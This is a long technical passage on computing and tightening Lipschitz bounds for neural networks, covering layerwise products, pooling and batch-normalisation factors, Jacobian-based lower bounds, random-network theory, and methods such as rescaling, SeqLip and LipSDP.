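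Tsuzuku and colleagues combine each batch normalisation layer with the convolution before it and compute one norm for the pair. This norm is never larger than the product of the two separate norms and can be much smaller. Suppose a convolution scales two channels by 10 and 0.1, and normalisation then scales them by 0.1 and 10. The separate norms multiply to 100, but the pair leaves its input unchanged and has norm 1.

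A residual block adds its input to the output of some layers, $f(x)=x+g(x)$. If $g$ has Lipschitz bound $C$, the block has bound $1+C$, because the distance between two outputs is at most the distance between the inputs plus $C$ times that distance. A block whose two convolutions have norms 2 and 3 therefore has bound $1+2\times3=7$. If the shortcut has its own layer, that layer's bound replaces the 1. If a network concatenates the outputs of two branches with bounds $L_1$ and $L_2$ instead of adding them, the bound is $\sqrt{L_1^2+L_2^2}$.

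Average pooling replaces each window of values with its mean. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a matrix and merge it with the neighbouring linear layer. The pooling matrix's norm is at most 1 and often lower, such as ½ for non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, and its factor depends on whether the windows overlap. If they do, one pixel can be the maximum of several windows, so raising it raises several outputs. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove that for a $k\times k$ window moving $s$ pixels at a time, the exact Lipschitz constant is $\lceil k/s\rceil$, which is $k/s$ rounded up. It is 1 for windows that do not overlap and 2 for the common choice of 3 × 3 windows with a stride of 2. They remark that other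 work sometimes overlooks this.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* introduced the layerwise method. Szegedy and colleagues computed AlexNet's convolutional norms with a Fourier formula and gave max pooling a factor of 1. But AlexNet's three max-pooling layers use overlapping 3 × 3 windows with a stride of 2, so each should have a factor of 2. This correction raises the product of the layer bounds from about 793,000 to about 6.3 million, before counting the normalisation layers.

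Other sources give different figures for AlexNet. Balan's lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Harmonic Analysis*, give Szegedy and colleagues' bound for the first layer as 20 instead of 2.75. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed 0.26 for the first layer of another trained copy. The norms depend on the trained weights and the scaling of the input, so a published figure cannot replace a calculation on the network in use.

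### Multiplying the factors

Once each residual block is reduced to a single factor, the bound is the product of the factors along the chain. For a deep network, adding the factors' logarithms is safer than multiplying the factors, because single-precision numbers overflow at about $3.4\times10^{38}$ and some real bounds are larger than that.

Preprocessing also counts as a layer in the bound. Image classifiers often subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the perturbation is measured on pixel values from 0 to 1, this division multiplies the bound by about 4.5.

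The procedure fails if any layer has no finite bound. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have none when their inputs are unrestricted.

### A lower bound to compare with

Judging how loose the product is requires a lower bound on $L$ for comparison. The norm of the Jacobian at any input is such a bound because $L$ is the supremum of those norms. The usual choice is the largest norm over a set of real inputs. Power iteration can estimate these norms too, and stopping it early still gives a valid lower bound because it underestimates them.

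The ratio of output distance to input distance for a pair of inputs is also a lower bound, but a much weaker one than the Jacobian norm. Zou and colleagues compared the two on the convolutional layers of AlexNet. The largest ratio among a million random pairs of photographs was 0.0073, while the largest Jacobian norm over just 500 photographs was 1.44, about 200 times higher. They found that the output changes this steeply only over very small distances, whereas two different photographs are far apart. Their product bound was 2,510, which is at most about 1,700 times too high according to the Jacobian norms, but would have looked 340,000 times too high from the pairs alone.

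Adversarial attacks are another way to search. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, attacked the training images of six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 steps per image and perturbations of length up to 0.5. The largest Jacobian norm at the attacked images was between 6% lower and 4% higher than at the originals. The ratio of output change to perturbation was lower still, by 17 to 21%. However, the attack was designed to cause misclassifications, and a search that directly maximizes the Jacobian norm might find larger values.

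A successful attack also gives a lower bound on $L$ without any derivatives. If an input has margin $M$ and a perturbation of length $r$ changes its class, the certified radius cannot exceed $r$, so $L\ge M/(\sqrt2\,r)$.

If the lower bound exceeds the product, the product is wrong, perhaps because someone used reshaped kernels or left out batch normalisation. In a deep network, a wrong product can still exceed the lower bound, because the gap between them may be wide enough to hide any error. Comparing the two on single layers or short blocks, where the gap is small, is much more likely to reveal mistakes.

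### How large the gap gets

Khromov and Singh tracked both bounds on the Lipschitz constant during training, using the layerwise product as the upper bound and the largest Jacobian norm over the training data as the lower bound. They wanted to learn how the constant behaves in ordinary networks, not to tighten either bound. One of their examples was small enough to compare both bounds with a close estimate of the true constant.

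They drew 45 points in the plane from three overlapping Gaussian classes and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers until it classified every point correctly. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. They then evaluated the Jacobian at a million points covering the square that held the data and found a maximum norm of 144.2. The lower bound was 6% below that maximum, and the product bound was 2.7 times as large as it. The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to them.

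The results were very different for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network built from residual blocks and trained on the photographs of ImageNet. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing one for each of the 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation as training the network, so they used 200,000 images. The product bound was already about $10^{27}$ before training began. After training, it exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. The gap was still growing at the end of training. According to their fitted trends, the product rose about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the lower bound rose by about a fifth.

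Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. On the smaller ResNet-18, 200,000 images gave a lower bound about 11% below the value for the full training set, and 50,000 images gave one 21% below. Khromov and Singh also blended pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms, and the norms at the blends were less than twice as high. A few hundred images are usually enough for a first test of whether a bound is vacuous.

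Gaps in networks of different depth are easier to compare as an average factor per layer, which is the $K$th root of the ratio for a network with $K$ weight layers.

| Network | Layers with weights | Product ÷ lower bound | Factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example (Khromov and Singh) | 3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| AlexNet, convolutional layers only (Zou and colleagues) | 5 | 1,700 | 4.4 |
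| ResNet-50 (Khromov and Singh) | 50 | about $10^{40}$ | 6.3 |

Forty orders of magnitude over 50 layers comes to a factor of $10^{40/50}\approx6.3$ per layer, which is how much a better method has to improve the bound per layer. Even when every layer's norm is exact, the product can be far too high, because the layers do not all reach their maximum stretch on the same input. Cutting each layer's factor in the ResNet-50 product by 10% would shrink the product about 200-fold, which removes only two of the 40 orders of magnitude.

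Some of the gap comes from how Khromov and Singh computed the product. They bounded batch normalisation separately from the convolutions, and bounding each convolution together with its batch normalisation would lower the product. They also gave all max pooling a factor of 1, but ResNet-50 has one overlapping max-pooling layer with a factor of 2, and including that factor would raise the product.

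### From the gap to a verdict

Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the certified radius it gives. Suppose the bound for a deep network is $10^{40}$ and the margin at some photograph is 10, a comfortable lead. The certified radius is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt2\times10^{40}}\approx7\times10^{-40}.$$

The smallest change to an ordinary digital image moves one value by one brightness level, a distance of $1/255$ or about 0.004. The guarantee therefore covers no image that the file format can store except the original photograph.

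Because $L$ is at least as large as the sampled value $L_{\text{low}}$, no valid global bound can certify a radius larger than $M/(\sqrt2\,L_{\text{low}})$. If the product bound certifies nothing at the required radius but this limit is well above it, a tighter global bound may be enough. If the limit is below the required radius for most inputs, the options are a local constant or a different network.

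The widest of the six networks that Khromov and Singh attacked had a lower bound of 106 on its Lipschitz constant. If its pixel values run from 0 to 1, certifying a radius of 36/255 with any global Lipschitz bound requires a margin of at least 21. It therefore makes sense to check such a network's margins before working on a tighter bound.

Tsuzuku and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find what weakened a small digit classifier's guarantee. Their product bound was about 39.9 times the largest gradient they found anywhere. Using the largest gradient near each input instead would have increased the certified radius by only another factor of 1.13, and the smallest successful attack was 1.82 times that radius. The three factors multiply to about 82, close to the ratio between the 0.97 that their attack needed and the 0.012 that their bound certified. Nearly all of the loss came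 from the loose product bound, so a tighter global bound would have helped that network far more than switching to a local one. These ratios are estimates, since a search for large gradients can miss the largest.

### What a sampled lower bound cannot do

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound better reflects how a network behaves around its data. Their checks support this, since the lower bound changed little when they added noise to the inputs, blended them or attacked them. For a researcher studying how smoothness changes with training or width, a lower bound that is 10% too low is far more informative than an upper bound that is $10^{40}$ times too high.

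The sampled maximum still cannot certify anything. A one-input network made of three ReLU units can be zero everywhere except on an interval of width 0.001, where it rises to 1 and falls back. If no data point lies in that interval, every sampled Jacobian is zero, but the Lipschitz constant is 2,000. Sampling worked well in the two-dimensional example, but the grid of a million points showed that even there the sampled value of 135.8 was below the true constant. The grid's maximum of 144.2 is also a lower bound, so only the upper bound of 389.1 can support a guarantee.

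## Why the product of layer norms outgrows the true constant

The layerwise product bound is exact only if every layer in turn amplifies one small change to the input as much as it can. Whenever the change leaving one layer doesn't point in a direction that the next layer amplifies most, the bound becomes too high by some factor. Over dozens of layers, these factors multiply into gaps like the one in ResNet-50.

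### The alignment condition

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a feed-forward network at an input $x$ is

$$J(x)=W_K\,D_{K-1}\,W_{K-1}\cdots D_1\,W_1,$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each activation in layer $k$ at that input. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

Let $v_k$ be the unit vector that $W_k$ stretches most, and let $u_k$ be the unit vector in the direction of its output, so that $W_kv_k=\|W_k\|_2\,u_k$. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the product bound equals the Lipschitz constant only if every $D_k$ maps $u_k$ to $v_{k+1}$, up to sign. This is hard to satisfy because the slopes in $D_k$ lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink the coordinates of $u_k$ but can't turn it freely. $D_ku_k$ keeps its full length only if every unit that carries part of $u_k$ has slope 1, in which case $D_k$ leaves $u_k$ unchanged. So $u_k$ must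 already be the direction that the next layer stretches most, up to sign.

How much a mismatch loosens the bound depends on the other singular values. If the largest one is much larger than the rest, only the part of the signal along $v_{k+1}$ matters, and the bound is too high by a factor of $1/|v_{k+1}\cdot D_ku_k|$. Scaman and Virmaux calculated this overlap for two independent random directions in a very wide layer, with the slopes chosen to maximize it. The maximum occurs when the active units are exactly those where the two vectors have coordinates of the same sign. The sum of $|u_iv_i|$ over all units tends to $2/\pi$, and half of it comes from those units, so the overlap tends to $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Five layers have four activations between them, so in this setting the product is at least $\pi^4\approx97$ times too high.

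Real inputs don't switch units on and off in the pattern that maximises the overlap. With a random half of 1,000 units on, the typical overlap is only about 0.02. But the remaining singular values of a real layer are not negligible, and they pass on much of what the top direction misses. Luo and colleagues add that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers are not independent in practice. Training can even align them. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ji and Telgarsky in which gradient descent aligned the layers of deep linear networks, which have no activations. So $1/\pi$ gives a sense of scale but doesn't predict the loss in any particular network.

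### Two networks with the same layer norms

Take a network with two inputs, no biases and 20 layers, with ReLU between them. The weight matrices alternate between

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$. But $B$ undoes $A$, so positive inputs pass through each pair of layers unchanged, while negative inputs become zero at the first ReLU and stay zero. The whole network therefore computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The alignment condition fails as badly as it can here, because $B$ shrinks the first coordinate, which is the one $A$ stretches most.

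If we replace every $B$ with another $A$, the first coordinate doubles 20 times and the Lipschitz constant is 1,048,576. The two networks have the same list of layer norms, so any formula that uses only the norms gives both the same bound, and none can improve on the product in general. A tighter method has to use some information about directions.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove a general result about layers that cancel in this way. Suppose that linear layers with square matrices multiply to the identity, so the true constant is 1. The product bound is then also 1 only if every layer has condition number 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. The proof is short. If $W_K\cdots W_1=I$, the first $K-1$ layers together form the inverse of the last one, so

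$$\|W_K\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2\;\ge\;\|W_K\|_2\,\|W_K^{-1}\|_2,$$

and the right-hand side is the condition number of $W_K$. The same argument works for every other layer. In the alternating example each condition number is 4, which already guarantees that the bound is at least four times too high.

### Random layers

Large gaps don't need specially built matrices. Before training, the weights of a ReLU network usually come from He initialisation, which draws each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, use a result from random matrix theory to estimate the norms. A Gaussian matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected spectral norm of at most $\sigma(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)$. For a square layer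 this is $\sqrt{2/n}\times2\sqrt n=2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, and wide layers come very close to it. Fifty such layers have a product bound of

$$(2\sqrt2)^{50}=2^{75}\approx3.8\times10^{22}\approx10^{22.6}.$$

A typical signal, meanwhile, does not grow. A random matrix with these weights stretches any fixed vector by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. About half the entries of the result are negative, so ReLU removes about half of the squared length, which brings the vector back to about its original length. The bound is too high by a factor of $2\sqrt2$ per layer. A factor of 2 comes from using the direction the matrix stretches most instead of a typical one, and the other $\sqrt2$ comes from assuming that ReLU removes nothing.

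A Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction, so the growth of a typical signal doesn't determine it. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the largest singular value of the Jacobian in very wide random networks. For $K$ square ReLU layers with He weights, its square is about $2eK$ when $K$ is large, with $e\approx2.718$. At 50 layers the Jacobian's norm is about $\sqrt{272}\approx16.5$. So at a typical input, even the growth in the worst direction is smaller than the product of the layer norms by a factor of about $2\times10^{21}$.

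That leaves the possibility that some unusual input is far steeper. A first attempt to rule this out, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, proved an upper bound on the expected constant that still contained the factor $(2\sqrt2)^H$ for $H$ hidden layers. The lower bound in the same work did not grow with depth. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, then found the true rate for wide networks without biases. With high probability,

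$$c\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)}\;\le\;L\;\le\;C\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $c$ and $C$ are fixed constants. The factor that depends on depth, $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$, is 1 for one hidden layer, 2.2 for 50 and 2.7 for 500. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from a slightly different scaling of the first and last layers. Geuchen and colleagues note that it disappears under the usual He initialisation.

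The logarithm comes from taking a maximum over inputs. The network's slopes at two unit-length inputs differ clearly when the inputs are about $1/H$ apart, and very roughly $H^d$ inputs fit at that spacing. The largest of $M$ independent Gaussian values grows like $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, which is $\sqrt{2d\ln H}$ when $M=H^d$.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding:

- The network is fully connected, uses ReLU and has a single output.
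- Every bias is zero.
- Every hidden layer has the same width $N$, with weight variance $2/N$, and the weights of the last layer have variance 1.
- The width is at least a constant times $d\,H^6\ln(eH)$.

For 50 hidden layers and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the last condition requires at least $2\times10^{14}$ units per layer, which no real network has. A weaker result needs much less width. At one fixed input, the length of the gradient is of order $\sqrt d$ at any depth if $N$ is at least a constant times $H^2\ln(eH)$, which is about 12,000 times that constant for 50 layers. The norm in Pennington and colleagues' calculation grows faster, as the square root of depth, because their networks have as many inputs as units in each layer. A change can therefore grow in many more directions.

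Less is known about networks with biases. Dirksen and colleagues prove that the lower bound still holds, but their upper bound then grows as $\sqrt H$, and they require the biases to come from symmetric distributions with bounded density. For $H = 50$, that growth is a factor of $\sqrt{50}\approx7$, still far below $10^{22}$. All these results describe networks before training, so they can't certify a trained one, but they show that the product bound is already vacuous at initialization.

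### Activations and biases

ReLU can also switch off a path completely, and the weights alone don't reveal this. Kuang and colleagues give a two-layer example:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Because $y$ is never negative, the input to the second ReLU is never positive, so $z$ is always zero. The product bound is $10^6$ and the true constant is 0. A neuron like the second one, whose input stays in the flat part of its activation for every network input, is called a dead neuron.

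This example also disproves Zhou and Schoellig's claim that a network's Lipschitz constant is at least the spectral norm of the product of all its weight matrices, with the activations left out. Here that norm is $10^6$, which exceeds the true constant. Their argument that the constant must grow exponentially with depth relies partly on this lower bound, so it doesn't carry over to ReLU networks as stated.

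Finding out whether a neuron is dead can take a lot of work. In another construction by Kuang and colleagues, a neuron computes

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b-a-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-a)\big),$$

where $t$ is the output of an earlier neuron, $a<b$, and $\alpha$ is a large weight, say a million. As $t$ rises from $a$ to $b$, the result falls with slope $-\alpha$, and everywhere else it is flat. If $t$ can take values between $a$ and $b$, the neuron contributes a slope of a million. If it can't, the neuron contributes nothing. Deciding which is the case requires the range of $t$ over all inputs, which depends on every weight and bias that comes before it.

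Biases matter even when all the neurons are active. Take one input $x$ and a hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. Each unit receives $x$ with weight 1, and the output weights alternate between $-1$ and $1$. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt{100}=10$, so the product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel in pairs and the output is always zero. If the biases alternate between $1$ and $-1$ instead, the network computes

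$$50\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)\big),$$

which has slope $-50$ between $-1$ and $1$. The weights are the same in both cases, but the true constant is 0 in one and 50 in the other. A method that ignores biases must therefore report at least 50 for both. Chaining five of the cancelling networks raises the product bound to $10^{10}$, although the output never changes.

Kuang and colleagues prove the same kind of result for tanh, which has no kinks. A smooth activation is still steepest at some point, and the biases determine whether the units reach their steepest points at the same input and whether their slopes then add or cancel.

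The product can also be high because of how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but can greatly raise the product. Rescaling the units can undo the increase.

### Residual blocks

The Lipschitz bound of a residual network can grow exponentially with depth even when every branch $g$ has Lipschitz constant 1. Each block $x+g(x)$ then has a bound of 2, so a chain of $K$ blocks has a bound of $2^K$, which is 65,536 for the 16 blocks in ResNet-50 and about $10^{15}$ for 50 blocks.

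The residual block $x+g(x)$ reaches its bound of 2 only if the branch $g$ and the shortcut change the output in the same direction, as when $g(x)=x$. If $g(x)=-x$, the block outputs zero. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length makes the result only $\sqrt2$ times as long. Over 20 blocks, this growth multiplies to a factor of 1,024, while the bound is 1,048,576.

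Branches with random weights add much less. Suppose each branch consists of two wide, square random matrices, each scaled to norm 1, with a ReLU between them. A matrix of this kind stretches a typical vector by about half its norm, so each one halves the vector's length. Each matrix therefore multiplies squared length by $\tfrac14$ and the ReLU multiplies it by $\tfrac12$, which gives $\tfrac14\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{32}$ for the branch. The branch's output is nearly perpendicular to the shortcut, so each block multiplies the squared length by about $1+\tfrac1{32}$. After 20 blocks a typical signal is only 36% longer, but the bound still allows growth by a factor of about a million.

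Trained residual networks can grow much faster than that. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) notes that their gradients still explode in many cases and that most of these networks rely on batch normalisation to prevent it.

### What happens when every layer has norm 1

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the product of norms 1 at any depth. The gap between this bound and the true constant remains, but it now appears as a signal that is too small.

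A wide, square layer with He weights keeps the length of a typical signal constant when ReLU follows it. Dividing its weights by 2.83 makes the signal shrink to about 0.35 of its length at every layer. After 20 layers the remaining fraction is

$$(2\sqrt2)^{-20}=8^{-10}\approx9\times10^{-10}.$$

The bound allows two inputs at distance 1 to have outputs at distance 1, but the outputs typically differ by about a billionth. If the last layer adds biases of around 1, single-precision arithmetic rounds such a difference away. Gradients shrink at the same rate as they pass back through the layers, so the first layers receive almost no training signal.

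For a ReLU network without biases, normalising the layers after training only rescales the output, so the certified radii stay the same. The constraint can increase the radii only if it is applied during training, when the weights can adapt to it.

There is some evidence that trained networks have this problem too. *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (2020) studies generative adversarial networks, in which a network that produces images trains against one that learns to detect fakes. On CIFAR-10, dividing each convolution by its actual norm made the gradients vanish and produced comparatively poor images. Dividing by the norm of the reshaped kernel, which is often smaller, kept the gradients stable. The paper hypothesises that the difference in scale explains these results, which fits the calculation above. However, dividing by the smaller norm can leave layers with norms above 1,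 so the network loses its Lipschitz guarantee.

*Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a similar limit in reinforcement learning. Normalising a few layers generally helped, but normalising more than half the layers of a five-layer network made performance worse. *GraN-GAN* (2021) attributes such drops in performance to the looseness of the layerwise bound and predicts that they will be larger in deeper networks.

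The shrinkage has two sources. Dividing by the largest singular value can leave the others very small. Orthogonal layers avoid this because all their singular values are equal, but ReLU still removes about half of the signal's squared length at each layer. Twenty random orthogonal layers with ReLU would reduce a typical signal to about a thousandth of its length. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) cites a related result by Pennington and colleagues that ReLU networks can't keep all the singular values of the Jacobian near 1.

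### A loose bound or a sensitive network

A product bound can be large because the analysis is poor or because the network really is sensitive, and in random networks we can tell these apart. Pennington and colleagues show that the growth of the Jacobian depends on a number $\chi$, the average factor by which one layer multiplies squared length. For ReLU, $\chi$ is half the weight variance times the width, and He initialisation sets it to exactly 1. The squared Jacobian norm at a typical input is roughly $\chi^K\times2eK$, so it grows exponentially with depth if $\chi$ is above 1 and shrinks exponentially if $\chi$ is below 1.

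The table gives the results for 50 wide, square ReLU layers with three different weight variances. The first row is the normalised network.

| Weight variance | $\chi$ | Norm of one layer | Product bound | Jacobian norm at a typical input | Bound ÷ Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(4n)$ | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | $4\times10^{-22}$ | $2\times10^{21}$ |
| $2/n$ (He) | 1 | 2.83 | $4\times10^{22}$ | 16.5 | $2\times10^{21}$ |
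| $4/n$ | 2 | 4 | $1\times10^{30}$ | $6\times10^{8}$ | $2\times10^{21}$ |

The ratio in the last column is the same in every row, because scaling the weights multiplies the bound and the function by the same factor, but the remedy differs between rows. With He weights, nearly all of the bound is looseness, so a tighter analysis could in principle bring it down to a useful size. With variance $4/n$, a tiny change to a typical input can grow by a factor of 600 million. No valid global bound can be smaller than that, so getting a useful bound requires changing the network.

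Haas and colleagues study the same growth at a fixed width. Their model multiplies random Gaussian matrices and switches units off at random after each one. They prove that the logarithm of the product's largest singular value, divided by the number of layers, converges to a constant as depth increases. For He weights, half the units on and a width of 100, their formula gives about $-0.01$, so the true norm shrinks by about 1% per layer in the long run. The product bound instead grows by a factor of about 2.83 per layer, which corresponds to a constant of $\ln 2.83\approx1.04$.

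A trained network has no such formula, but an engineer can make the same comparison by measurement. This means computing the norm of the Jacobian from the input to each layer at a few hundred real inputs and comparing it with the running product of the layer bounds. If the Jacobian norms stay level while the product climbs, the bound is loose, at least around those inputs. If both climb, the network amplifies small changes. Late in ResNet-50's training, both rose, but the product rose much faster than the largest sampled Jacobian norm. The rise in the sampled norm was real growth, and most of the product's additional rise was probably looseness.

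The product of layer norms is sometimes close to the true constant. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses training runs that fail because the loss suddenly shoots up. If the signals entering each layer line up with the direction that the layer stretches most, the layers nearly meet the alignment condition. The gradient then grows roughly as the product of the spectral norms, and each training step raises those norms further. A tighter bound would gain very little in such a network, because the layers reach their worst cases together.

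## Tightening the bound of a trained network

Several methods can lower a trained network's Lipschitz bound without changing the network. They use information about directions and slopes that the layer norms leave out, and they usually take longer the more of it they use. The improvements measured on trained networks by Scaman and Virmaux and by Kuang and colleagues were all below a factor of 10. An improvement of that size is useful for a three-layer network but makes little difference when the product of the layer norms is $10^{40}$ times too high.

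### Rescaling between layers

The cheapest method relies on the fact that diagonal matrices can change places in a product. In the Jacobian, the matrix $D_k$ of activation slopes is diagonal, so $D_k=\Lambda_kD_k\Lambda_k^{-1}$ for any diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ with positive entries. Grouping each $\Lambda_k$ with the weights next to it and taking norms gives

$$L\le\|W_K\Lambda_{K-1}\|_2\;\|\Lambda_{K-1}^{-1}W_{K-1}\Lambda_{K-2}\|_2\cdots\|\Lambda_1^{-1}W_1\|_2$$

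for any activation whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. Setting every $\Lambda_k$ to the identity gives back the ordinary product bound. An optimiser can then look for better values, and if it stops early, the bound is still valid.

In the 20-layer network that alternates $A$ and $B$, rescaling makes the bound exact. With $\Lambda_k=A$ after each $A$ layer and the identity after each $B$ layer, every factor becomes the norm of the identity matrix. The bound falls from 1,048,576 to 1, the true Lipschitz constant.

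Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units to 97% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its product bound was 26.78. Rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE, a more thorough method, lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. For networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, the two methods gave almost the same bound.

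### Choosing which units are on

The exact constant is hard to compute because it depends on which ReLU units can be on together. Scaman and Virmaux prove this with a network that adds up the outputs of one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_j\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)$. Its gradient at any input is the sum of the weight vectors $w_j$ of the units that are on. If the vectors are linearly independent, every pattern of on and off units occurs at some input. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest sum over any subset of the vectors, and 100 units have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Finding the best subset means maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a hypercube, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

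Their method, SeqLip, avoids searching all the layers together. It lets every activation slope take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not an input could produce it, and then treats each activation layer separately. Write the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix as $W_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$. SeqLip shares the singular values of each inner matrix between the activations on either side by taking their square roots:

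$$L\le\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\;\max_{D}\;\big\|\tilde\Sigma_{k+1}V_{k+1}^\top\,D\,U_k\tilde\Sigma_k\big\|_2.$$

Here $D$ ranges over diagonal matrices with entries between 0 and 1, and $\tilde\Sigma_k$ is $\Sigma_k^{1/2}$, except in the first and last layers, where it is $\Sigma_k$. Each factor measures how well the directions one layer stretches can line up with those the next layer stretches. For the alternating network, this bound is 2.

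Scaman and Virmaux tested SeqLip on ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, which are small enough for a grid search to estimate the true Lipschitz constant. At four layers, SeqLip lowered the bound from 33.0 to 21.5, and the grid-search estimate was 6.6. At ten layers, it lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, and the estimate was 17.1. SeqLip reduced the bound by a larger factor at ten layers, but the reduced bound was still about 144 times the estimate, compared with about 3 times at four layers.

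Above about 20 units per layer, trying every on-off pattern takes too long, so SeqLip uses a greedy search instead. The greedy result was within 1% of the exact maximum wherever the two could be compared. But a search that misses the maximum gives a number that is too low, so the result may not be an upper bound, as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*.

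### Using the slopes of the activations

The product bound assumes only that an activation never increases a distance. That would also allow a slope of $-1$, but the slopes of ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all lie between 0 and 1. The difference matters when two units have output weights of opposite sign. Take

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+b_2).$$

The network's slope is 3 when only the first unit is on, $-2$ when only the second is on and 1 when both are. A method that ignores the biases therefore can't prove a bound below 3. The product of the two weight norms is $\sqrt{13}\times\sqrt2\approx5.10$. Rescaling lowers it only to 5, which would be the bound if the two units' activation functions could have slopes of opposite signs.

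A cheap way to use the sign of the slope is to split each activation into a linear part and a remainder, which *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) calls a loop transformation. An activation with slopes between 0 and 1 equals $v/2+r(v)$, where the slope of $r$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. For one hidden layer this gives

$$L\le\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|_2+\tfrac12\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2,$$

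which is never larger than the product bound. In the example it is $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times5.10=3.05$, and rescaling the second term lowers it to 3.

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, uses the slope condition on every unit together. Suppose that the input to an activation changes by $\Delta v$ and its output by $\Delta z$. If all its slopes lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

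$$(\Delta z-\alpha\,\Delta v)(\Delta z-\beta\,\Delta v)\le0.$$

For $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, this becomes $\Delta z(\Delta v-\Delta z)\ge0$. Now take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. The changes in the hidden units form a vector $\Delta z$, and the output changes by $W_2\Delta z$. Multiply each unit's inequality by a number $t_i\ge0$ and add them up. With the $t_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, the result is

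$$\Delta z^\top T(W_1\Delta x-\Delta z)\ge0.$$

The goal is to prove that $\|W_2\Delta z\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta x\|^2$, which makes $\sqrt\rho$ a Lipschitz bound. It is enough to show that

$$\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_2\Delta z\|^2-2\,\Delta z^\top T(W_1\Delta x-\Delta z)\ge0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, because the last term subtracts something that is never negative for a real pair of inputs. The left-hand side is a quadratic form, and it is never negative exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite:

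$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho I&-W_1^\top T\\-TW_1&2T-W_2^\top W_2\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The entries of this matrix are linear in $\rho$ and $T$, so finding the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. In the two-unit example, the best multipliers are $t_1=1$ and $t_2=1.5$, which give $\rho=9$ and a bound of exactly 3.

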